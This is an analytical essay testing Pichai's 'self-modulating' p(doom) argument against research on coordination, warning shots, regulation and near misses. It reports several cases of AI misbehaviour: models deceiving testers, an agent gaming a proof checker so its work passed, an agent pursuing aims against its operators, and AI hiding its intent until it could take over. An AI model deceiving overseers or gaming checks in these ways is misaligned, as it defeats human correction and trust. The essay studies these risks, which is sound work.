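# Will rising AI risk make humanity coordinate? Sundar Pichai's argument and the evidence

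## What Pichai said and what the argument assumes

The self-correction argument is that rising risk from artificial intelligence (AI) will itself prompt people to coordinate and reduce the risk. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, made the argument in June 2025 on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher. Google is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so Pichai's decisions affect how large the risk becomes.

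People who work on AI use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will destroy human civilisation or cause human extinction. The feared causes range from malicious people using a powerful system as a weapon to humans losing control of one. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collects some well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Google's rival Anthropic, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, so his estimate and Hinton's are for different events. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so each estimate is a personal belief that nobody can check.

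### The exchange on Fridman's podcast

Fridman brought up p(doom) about 44 minutes into the episode of 5 June 2025. He called it a "ridiculous concept", put his own estimate at about 10%, and asked Pichai for his. Pichai gave no number in his answer, which lasts about a minute and a half and appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He said that he had always thought people must work very hard to harness AI so that it turns out well, and that the p(doom) question sometimes comes up in Google's office kitchens. He also said that someone who runs a large organisation and can align its incentives can achieve "pretty much anything", but conceded that "it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way".

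Pichai argued that "if p(doom) is actually high, at some point, all of humanity is aligned" in preventing the outcome, and people will therefore make more progress against it. He found this ironic, called it a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem, and said it made him "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios". He added, "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and said he had "a lot of faith in humanity kind of rising up to meet that moment".

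Fridman agreed that people come together as a threat becomes "more concrete and real". He added that a full accounting should include the probability of doom without AI, because AI might rescue civilisation from other threats, and Pichai agreed. That comparison is relevant to whether building AI is worth the risk, but not to whether alarm about AI would reduce the risk.

The episode opens with a highlights reel, where the transcript reads "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", the reverse of what Pichai meant. In the main passage, between 00:44:34 and 00:47:32, he affirms that the risk is high. A false start probably explains the difference. An automatic transcript of the same audio, Metacast's *#471* (2025), has a comma after "that doesn't mean", where Pichai seems to have dropped one sentence and begun another. He also says he has faith in humanity to rise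 to the challenge, which would make little sense unless he had first admitted that the risk is serious. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that he had "conceded" a high underlying risk. In October 2026, in an interview that Alex Kantrowitz published as *Sundar Pichai*, he still called it "reasonable to be worried".

Some coverage credited Pichai with a more developed theory than he offered. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2025) described a four-stage loop in which perceived danger raises awareness, awareness brings international cooperation, cooperation speeds up safety research, and the research lowers the risk. It cited the ozone treaty, the Covid-19 vaccines and the nuclear arms agreements as precedents, but Pichai cited no history in the p(doom) exchange. The site's loop also begins with danger that people perceive, whereas Pichai began with danger that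 is "actually high", which can exist for a long time before anyone notices.

### Underlying and residual risk

Pichai's use of the word "underlying" suggests that he was distinguishing two risks. Underlying risk is the probability of catastrophe if society does nothing new to prevent it, and residual risk is the probability that remains after counting society's response. If he meant only one risk, he contradicted himself by calling it high and being optimistic about it. His position is consistent if he thinks the underlying risk is high and the residual risk is much lower, in which case society's response must account for the entire difference.

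His central sentence also has to be read as referring to two quantities, because with only one it would mean "if p(doom) is high, p(doom) will not be high". Pichai is then claiming that a high underlying risk causes a response, which leaves a low residual risk.

The distinction between underlying and residual risk also shows why his answer is hard to compare with other people's. Fridman asked how likely AI was to destroy civilisation without asking Pichai to set aside what people might do about it, so the question is most naturally read as one about residual risk. Pichai gave no number for either risk. He used an adjective to describe the underlying risk and said only how he felt about the residual risk. Published estimates are similarly vague. Two people may both say 20% but disagree a great deal about how dangerous the technology is, because one assumes business as usual and the other has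 already allowed for new laws and better safety research. The 2025 Axios column set Pichai's remark beside Musk's figure and a range of 10% to 25% for Amodei, without indicating whether any of the three men was counting society's response.

A forecast of high underlying risk may be a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people act on it, as when a warning that a town will flood leads it to raise its levee in time. Pichai in effect treats a high p(doom) this way, though whether the feedback between forecast and response settles at a low level of risk is partly a mathematical question.

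Success would be hard to verify. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the response may have prevented it, or the risk may have been low from the start. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord made this distinction for climate change. Human action reduced the risk by putting emissions on a lower path than business as usual would have produced. Scientists also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less probable too, but only because scientists had learned more about the climate. If estimates of AI risk fall over the coming years, the fall will count as evidence for Pichai only to the extent that people reduced the risk itself.

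### The four premises

Pichai was answering a question on a podcast, and he did not set his reasoning out in steps. Spelled out, it rests on four premises, each of which takes for granted that the ones before it hold:

1. The danger becomes visible before it is irreversible.
2. Enough people with power believe it.
3. Their alarm turns into joint action.
4. The action works in time.

Pichai's argument assumes that people will be able to see the danger. He said that humanity aligns if p(doom) "is actually high", but people respond to evidence of a risk rather than to its actual level. Fridman's paraphrase, in which the threat becomes concrete, is closer to what the argument requires. The evidence might come from a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe and reveals a larger danger. Ord describes Covid-19 as a warning shot for pandemics in general, because a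 catastrophe that upends daily life everywhere was almost unthinkable in 2019 and is now easy to imagine. With AI, the source of the danger might conceal it. Axios reported in 2025 that engineers testing language models have repeatedly found them trying to trick people about their aims, and that the companies do not know why the models respond as they do. If the first unmistakable sign of danger is an event that nobody can undo, the warning will come too late to help.

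The argument needs only certain people to believe the risk is high, rather than "all of humanity". A few executives, heads of government and large investors could slow or redirect the most advanced work, and a worried public matters mainly through its influence on them. But because there is no agreed way to calculate the odds, two well-informed people can draw opposite lessons from the same incident, and the one in charge may be the one who is unconcerned. The people who are most worried also sometimes leave the places where decisions are made. According to Axios, at least ten people had resigned from the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology by June 2025. When they resign, the public learns what insiders believe, but fewer people who share that belief remain inside the companies.

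Pichai himself saw joint action as the difficulty. In a collective action problem, all would gain from restraint, but each gains by leaving it to the others. The usual example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea, even though every captain may understand what is happening to the fish. In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers described their own industry in similar terms. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Governments reason the same way. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in to stop an AI danger that was out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause if the United States did.

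This is also why the comparison with a large organisation adds little support to the argument. A chief executive can align incentives because he sets them. Later in the same interview, Pichai discussed hard decisions such as merging Google's two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind. His staff may object vehemently, he said, but eventually the person in charge has to decide and "just ask people to commit", in the wording of the Metacast transcript. Nobody has the authority to ask that of the United States and China, or of Google and its competitors. Pichai conceded as much with "very tough". He relied on fear instead, assuming that a large enough shared danger would make humanity cooperate as incentives make a firm's staff cooperate. He may be right, but the analogy gives no reason to think so, because firms do not rely on mortal danger to get their staff to cooperate.

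The last premise is that a remedy exists and will arrive soon enough. Pichai's confidence that one exists was general. He thought humanity could solve a problem, "whatever" it is, if it put its mind to it. *Pacing the Frontier* is more guarded. It says the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately. On that account, if companies and governments agreed tomorrow to slow down, they would first have to work out how to do it and how to check on one another.

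Elsewhere in the conversation, Pichai gave reasons for concern about timing. He told Fridman that AI was progressing faster than any earlier technology, that its ceiling was unclear, and that it could improve itself. The faster AI advances, the less time there is between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Unity may also end before the work is done. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. In his reading, it did so for a few months during the pandemic, then split along the old national and political lines.

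The conclusion needs all four. If the risk isn't visible, nobody has anything to react to. If powerful people don't believe the evidence, no decision-maker acts on it. If people are alarmed but don't act together, frightened developers keep racing, cutting caution because each stands to gain by reaching a capability first. If they do act together but fail, or succeed a year late, the underlying risk remains. Civilisation might survive in any of these cases, perhaps because the danger was smaller than people feared or because one company solved the technical problem alone, but that would not be self-correction.

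An example shows how much the chain demands. Suppose that each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The numbers are only illustrative, and most people would call 80% good odds. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or about 41%. Suppose also that the underlying risk is 30%, and that the response removes the risk entirely if it succeeds and does nothing if it fails. The residual risk is 30% × (1 − 0.41), or roughly 18%. That is a real improvement, and it is still close to the top of Musk's estimate, which few people would call optimistic. To get the residual risk down to 3%, the chain would have to hold nine times in ten, and each step would need a probability of about 97%. One weak link does a lot of damage. With three steps at 80% and joint action at 20%, the chain holds about one time in ten.

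The arithmetic deserves some suspicion, because someone who split the argument into eight steps and carelessly gave each of them 80% would get 17% without having learned anything new about AI. A real response could also lower the risk without removing it, and a society that ignored the first warning might act on the second. These points favour Pichai, but all four premises must still hold at least once, in order, before the damage is done.

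The probabilities also depend on whether people believe the argument. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else is expected to bear or repair the damage, as when a driver parks carelessly because he is insured. A developer who trusts humanity to coordinate as the risk rises has a reason to leave that work to others. If enough developers and governments reason this way, the joint action they are counting on becomes less likely.

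## The case that people will respond in time

People who share Pichai's optimism can reply to the worry about moral hazard that no insurance could compensate for a catastrophe that kills everybody. Developers and heads of government would die too, so they have a selfish reason to act once they see the danger.

Pichai and Fridman gave the simplest version of the optimistic view, that a concrete threat unites people and that humanity can solve any problem it commits to solving. The closest thing to evidence of past success in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode is Pichai's account of growing up in Chennai. His family waited five years for a telephone, which turned a two-hour trip to ask for blood test results into a five-minute call. During a drought they queued for about eight buckets of water from a truck, and many years later they had hot running water.

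These memories explain why he trusts technology, but they are weak evidence about how people will respond to danger. Families wanted telephones and hot water and could get them without anyone else having to show restraint, but holding back a risky AI project requires someone to give up profit or power.

Pichai also hoped AI would help with the hardest problems. Just after the p(doom) exchange, he imagined the American and Chinese presidents talking through Beam, Google's lifelike video-calling system, with live translation. Better calls might help two governments that already want a deal, but they wouldn't change what either would lose by slowing down.

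### Developers who fix faults as they appear

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more detailed argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He now heads Google DeepMind's safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks.

Shah estimated a 90% or so chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals. He assumed that the specialist field of AI safety had vanished, but that its past work and conscientious AI researchers remained. He admitted that 90% felt "way too confident". The other 10% is the risk that remains after accounting for what ordinary developers would do about the problem. It excludes other dangers, such as people using AI as a weapon.

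Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, systems will fail in small ways before any of them can fail in a way that kills everyone. He expected researchers to notice the small failures, look for the cause and correct it. He knew that others expected companies to patch the symptom and release the product again. To support his own view, he pointed out that after someone noticed AI systems were not particularly fair, a great deal of research on fairness followed.

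The example shows that a visible fault attracts researchers. It doesn't show that they fix it before the damage is done, and Shah did not claim that. Companies kept deploying the systems, and he thought they were right to because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. Deploying a system before its faults are fixed is reasonable only when society can bear the harm in the meantime.

A system that hid its faults would keep people from fixing them. Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, because people would switch off a machine that was openly working against them. But he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed a deception before the fatal one. His interviewer, Asya Bergal, suggested that researchers might mistake deception for some other fault. Shah expected someone to investigate, but conceded that he had no particular argument to rule this out. He also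 allowed for a route without deception, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI systems that do the work better, until people have little say in it. This could happen without any single failure for a developer to fix.

Bergal also asked whether competition would push companies ahead despite safety failures. Shah thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading. A nuclear threat works because one side can hurt the other, whereas an AI that destroys humanity also destroys whoever built it. Developers who believe their system could be lethal therefore have a good reason to be cautious. That reason is weaker for those who think the risk is tiny and the reward enormous, which is easy to believe because nobody can measure the odds.

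Shah's confidence depends heavily on progress being gradual, by which he meant free of large jumps, even if it is fast. He said that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, maybe more. Since his overall figure was 10%, this implies he thought such a jump had at most about a one in seven chance (0.10 ÷ 0.70), even if gradual progress carried no risk. Both figures are rough, but by the same reasoning, someone who thinks a jump is as likely as not would get a risk of at least 35%.

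Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, was also fairly hopeful that year. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described several "saving throws", ways things could still turn out well after something else had gone wrong. But the podcast 80,000 Hours introduced his 2026 Hinton Lectures as a case that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. Fast progress could still be gradual in Shah's sense, but it would leave people less time to notice and correct a fault.

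In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Shah said he still expected to see many of the problems in advance. He was speaking for himself and not for Google. He added that an AI might behave well until it had the power to succeed, so safeguards developed on weaker systems must keep working when systems become strong enough to take over. He worries that systems whose reasoning people cannot follow will be hard to oversee, and he thought current systems had not yet posed that problem. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of today's models, so his optimism depends mostly on what he expects researchers to do.

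He put little faith in companies' promises because a company can usually get out of a commitment if it wants to. He preferred outside evaluators with enough access to check what companies do, though he was unsure whether the political climate allowed it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which researchers set a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents then denounced the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, although nobody had told them to. This fits Shah's expectation that misbehaviour will first appear where it does little harm. But noticing the cheating was not enough to stop it. The objectors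 could not punish the cheats or call in the experimenters, and the researchers thought that such powers could have contained the cheating.

### Harm that brings regulation and backlash

Shah's argument is mainly about developers. In a report written at Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues describe a response from the rest of society. The report considers how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They list seven possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of training data and the rising difficulty of research. The last is a deliberate slowdown, which could follow accidents, misuse, military or political abuse, or wider social harm.

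The process they describe starts with a public that is already uneasy. They cite research from 2021 that found widespread concern about advanced AI and strong support for regulating it, even when the question presented regulation as slowing the benefits. After a large, visible accident or a credible near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), voters would want tighter rules, courts and legislatures might make developers liable for more of the damage, and regulators could lower the capability level at which a model needs approval. Some laws already require safety evaluations or incident reports for the most capable models. A company could then have the technology and the money to build a much larger model but find it politically, legally or commercially impossible.

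This argument is more persuasive than Pichai's picture of an aligned humanity because it doesn't require everyone to agree. A liability rule can make recklessness expensive for each company, whether or not its competitors agree to anything. The argument also supports Shah's, because a slowdown gives researchers more time between generations of AI, and his whole case depends on their having that time.

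Genewein and colleagues were forecasting the speed of AI, however, and did not claim that a slowdown would come or that it would make AI safe. They call it a plausible factor whose importance is an open question. They think economic and military rivalry may override the pressure to slow down, and that strict rules in one country may drive development to another with weaker oversight. They describe harmonised international standards as elusive and perhaps unrealistic. A backlash could therefore succeed in one country but do much less to reduce the global risk. The survey evidence is also limited, since people who tell a researcher they favour regulation may not base their vote on it.

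### Growing richer and buying safety

Some economists expect a response even without an accident. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, on the site For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that poor people can't focus on much beyond their livelihoods, but as people grow richer they care more about risks to life and spend more on reducing them. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, a researcher at Oxford, model this mathematically for dangerous technologies in general.

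The model has a single planner who decides how much society consumes. Technology, A, sets the most that it could consume. The planner picks a share x, between 0 and 1, so that consumption is A × x, and society gives up the rest for safety. It might do so by banning a dangerous production process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, is

hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β,

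where k is a constant, α sets how strongly technology raises the risk, and β sets how strongly sacrifices for safety lower it.

In the paper's numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. Suppose society starts out consuming everything, and technology then doubles. If society consumes the whole gain, the hazard rate also doubles. If it keeps consumption at the old level, x falls to one half and the hazard rate becomes 2 × ¼, half of what it was. A society whose technology is improving can therefore choose to become safer without consuming less.

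Whether it chooses to depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^−γ, so a higher γ means a faster decline. The paper uses a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, which means that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to about 35% of what it was. Survival becomes more valuable as consumption grows, because a catastrophe would destroy a better future.

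While society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. At a certain level of wealth, the last unit of consumption is worth no more than the safety gained by giving it up. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of what society could consume, and if γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution rising and then falling as countries develop. The pattern appears however heavily the planner discounts the future.

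In the paper's simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, while technology grows by 2% a year. By the paper's formulas, consumption in the long run grows by only 0.8% a year and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year, which would halve it in about 170 years. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, even though the planner makes the best possible decision at every step. The authors chose some of the inputs to produce these values for today's risk and the peak, so the simulation shows the shape of the curve but can't be used to predict when risk will start to fall.

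Some spending fits the pattern. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Trammell and Aschenbrenner report sharp rises in the share of spending that goes to health and in research spending on alternative energy. The energy example is more relevant because cleaner energy protects everyone, including those who paid nothing, as AI safety would, whereas people who buy health care mostly protect themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk as of 2020. They think this is probably far too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also serve other purposes.

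The model's optimistic result depends on its parameter values. If β is no larger than α, society cannot lower the risk even by putting all its growth into safety, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly for civilisation to have any chance of long-term survival. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the work, similarly warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy raises the risk steeply and research soon yields less and less.

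The 2024 version of the paper uses the curve to argue that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, because it shortens the dangerous middle period. The revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), is more cautious. It finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, which implies that growth can also be too fast. The 2024 version limits its conclusion to balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the risk speeds up together. AI capabilities could easily outrun the rest. In one of the paper's examples, safety policy follows a fixed timetable while technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero.

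A larger problem is that no one in the real world has the planner's role. In a forum discussion of the earlier version, one commenter quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attaches a similar condition to the result, which is that the risk falls unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. The planner also knows the hazard rate, so the model assumes that people see the danger, believe it and act together. It shows why a united and well-informed world would want more safety as it grew richer, but Pichai still needs a reason to expect the world to be united and well informed.

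A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* describes further doubts. He objected that the earlier model made consumption the source of the risk, when new technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model, in which technology raises the hazard rate directly, withstands this criticism. But Thorstad also pointed out that real societies may not do what is best for them, a problem that improving the hazard rate formula cannot resolve.

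### What optimists should expect to see

People can check much of this before any catastrophe. If Shah is right, AI systems will deceive people in minor ways before they can do so disastrously, and researchers will notice. Developers will then change how they train and oversee their systems, and the fault will not return in a more sophisticated form in the next model. If developers had to keep patching the same fault over several generations of models, that would be evidence against his view, as would a sudden leap in capability. Shah said that studies of how people dealt with earlier technologies, or of how AI researchers handle problems now, could change his mind.

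If the backlash argument is right, serious incidents should change law and business, for example through stricter approval rules or court rulings against developers. The clearest sign would be a company giving up a larger model that it could afford to build and expected to sell at a profit. It would be evidence against the argument if public anger faded and the rules stayed the same, or if the work moved to a more permissive country.

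If the economists are right, the share of AI spending that goes to safety should grow. A larger safety budget would not be enough to show this, because a company that doubles all its spending doubles its safety budget too. The share should also rise first in the richest countries, which need extra consumption least. Those countries are also competing hardest to lead in AI, so their budgets would be a demanding test of whether greater wealth leads to more caution.

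## The case that it will take a visible accident

The backlash that Genewein and colleagues describe begins with an accident. Many people who work on AI policy think governments will do very little until AI has visibly hurt people or come close to it, even if the probability of future harm is high. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers expect strict and costly measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses.

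Pichai said that humanity would align if the risk was high. The argument in this section is that people coordinate in response to harm they can see, and high risk does not always come with visible harm. A technology with a 30% chance of ending civilisation might work well and alarm nobody until the day it fails, while a far safer one might have a bad accident in its first year and face heavy regulation from then on.

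The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 is one example of a visible shock that led to government action. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year later, and the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. The essay argues that such a shock tells people little they could not have known already, but makes them grasp what the known facts imply. Sputnik is an uncomfortable model for AI safety because it made the United States spend more and move faster.

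### Focusing events and policy windows

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. He thought that statistics and programme evaluations often fail to get officials' attention, and that problems "need a little push". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory and the research that followed.

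He described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream holds the proposals people have already worked out. The politics stream consists of which party governs, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and advocates have a chance to push their proposal through. An accident supplies a problem and perhaps a change of mood, but somebody must already have written the proposal.

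Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined Kingdon's loose idea precisely enough to measure it. His "potential focusing event" is sudden, relatively rare, and known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. It causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

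An estimate of p(doom) meets hardly any of these conditions. It arrives gradually, it concerns people everywhere, and specialists discuss it for years before the public hears of it. Real harm can also fail to meet them. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it was neither sudden, nor a surprise to experts, nor confined to one place. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020 and studied how Covid policy developed. The pandemic profoundly changed what the press and Congress discussed, but by early 2021 it had led to little learning that would help with similar hazards. Harm from AI could be just as gradual and widespread.

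### From an accident to a law

The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is an example of this process. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills when the tanker ran aground off Alaska. The accident drew attention to a specific failure and broke the deadlock. Legislators looked for a remedy and, while people still cared, passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

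The process can stall at each of these stages. Many disasters get a burst of news coverage, but government never seriously considers what to do about them. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows more often open as experience of the same problem accumulates. This counts against the hope that one dramatic AI accident will be enough to make humanity coordinate, though a series of smaller ones might be.

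Attention can also turn into a fight over what happened. School shootings dominate the news and the political agenda but do not often change policy, because each side promotes its own account of the cause and the solution. Similarly, after an AI accident, one group would blame the developer, another the person who misused the system, and a third the victim's outdated security, and each would favor a different law.

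Those who already control an issue have an advantage in that fight. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains the idea of a "policy monopoly", which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993. A policy monopoly is a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it, and it can keep policy unchanged for long periods. AI companies may gain a similar position, since governments depend on them for much of what they know about the most capable models.

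Even a new law may not address the cause. Many laws passed after a disaster only send more money to existing programmes, without any review of whether those programmes worked. Birkland has since called his original theory "rather mechanistic" and questioned its suggestion that events lead people to learn about the real problem.

There is also little time to act before public concern fades. In the cycle that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972, the public discovers a problem with alarm, then loses interest as it becomes clear how much people would have to sacrifice to solve it. For AI that sacrifice could be large, because a serious slowdown would mean giving up products, profits and perhaps military advantage.

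### What an AI warning shot must do

An AI accident can start this process and direct it at the larger danger only if it is severe enough to alarm people and clearly caused by AI. People must also see it as a sign of worse to come, and enough of society must survive to respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, gives a more detailed list of conditions, including that the event should be sudden and unexpected. It then grades several kinds of accident against that list. The grades are matters of judgement, but the cases behind them are useful.

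An accident's severity depends more on what people feel than on the technical damage. In 2015 a cyberattack on three Ukrainian energy companies cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Harm that grows in small steps may never provoke such a reaction. Police and soldiers have used drones in increasingly violent roles, including to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024, and each step caused at most regional outrage.

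The most lethal accident might be among the hardest to trace to AI. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen, the pathogen might carry no sign of it. Scientists still have not settled where Covid-19 or the 1918 influenza began. The company that ran the model might find the conversation in its records, but it might also have deleted them or choose not to disclose what it found. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the attackers changed their code so quickly that it revealed their use of AI. But when an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators could not immediately confirm whether AI was involved.

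People may correctly blame AI for harm and still draw a lesson that speeds up its development. After Anthropic disrupted a largely autonomous hacking campaign that had used its Claude model in 2025, it argued that the abilities the attackers exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. That may well be true, and it is a reason to build more capable models. A pandemic would also strengthen the case for AI in medicine. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties among its personnel by up to 30%, and a public that hears this is likely to want robots for its own army. All of these events show that AI is powerful. A warning shot will produce restraint only if people conclude that developers can't control what they are building, and it is harder for an accident to convince them of that.

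Finally, the accident has to come while there is still time to respond. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from the point of no return, which could come earlier and pass unnoticed, perhaps while people are quite content. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

The need for a survivable accident raises a difficulty for Pichai, because higher risk does not by itself make a survivable accident more likely to come before a fatal one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a survivable accident is nine times as likely as a fatal one in any given year. The chance that the survivable one comes first is then 90%. If AI becomes more dangerous and both kinds of accident become twice as likely, the chance is still 90%, though both tend to come sooner. The odds would improve only if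 the likelihood of survivable accidents grew faster than that of fatal ones.

### Whether the rules would notice

Some dangerous events will never be visible unless a company has to report them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether reporting rules would catch the events they are meant to catch. They designed a framework with eight criteria, such as whether AI was a cause, how bad the harm was and whether it crossed borders, and applied it to ten documented incidents and variations on them. Each incident could require international coordination, a lesser alert or no international response.

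Under the framework, five of the ten incidents warranted coordination, two an alert and three no action. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. It assigned only an alert to a case in which an autonomous agent pursued aims at odds with those of its operators, and it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Those two cases resemble the feared catastrophes more closely than most of the others do. Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own design, so the count is weak evidence of how often real regulators would miss something.

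Their comparison with existing law is stronger evidence, because AI laws mostly require harm before an incident counts. California's SB 53, which covers frontier models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm to have occurred in nearly every category of serious incident. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in the two laws that doesn't require confirmed harm, a provision of SB 53 on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. International health rules are much stricter and require a country to report a single case of smallpox.

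The laws also judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour, and any one of them might look like a moderate harm. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem can't be tied to a particular day. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators copy banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed it.

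### Why near misses often reassure

In a series of experiments, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that near misses often make people less cautious, even though a near miss reveals a danger without hurting anybody and so should be an ideal warning.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, but rated the manager of the failed mission differently. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on how often equipment failed, and also told one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to choose the risky option.

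Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied decisions about hurricanes and floods in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Risk professionals, like members of the public, took less care after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Some near misses do alarm people, and later experiments examined what sets them apart. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard about a near miss that had done no damage, and a third heard about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take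 risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic, which accounted for the difference.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in scenarios about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people take more risk after a near miss they see as a disaster that did not occur, and more care after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". The same event can be either, depending on how somebody describes it.

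A little reassurance is reasonable when a dangerous event passes without harm. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be good, failing once in a hundred times, or poor, failing half the time. If nobody knows why the harm was avoided, the chance that the safeguard is poor drops from 50% to about 34%. But if engineers discover that the safeguard failed and something unrelated prevented the harm, the chance rises to about 98%. Both cases end without harm, so the public can tell them apart only if someone investigates and publishes the findings.

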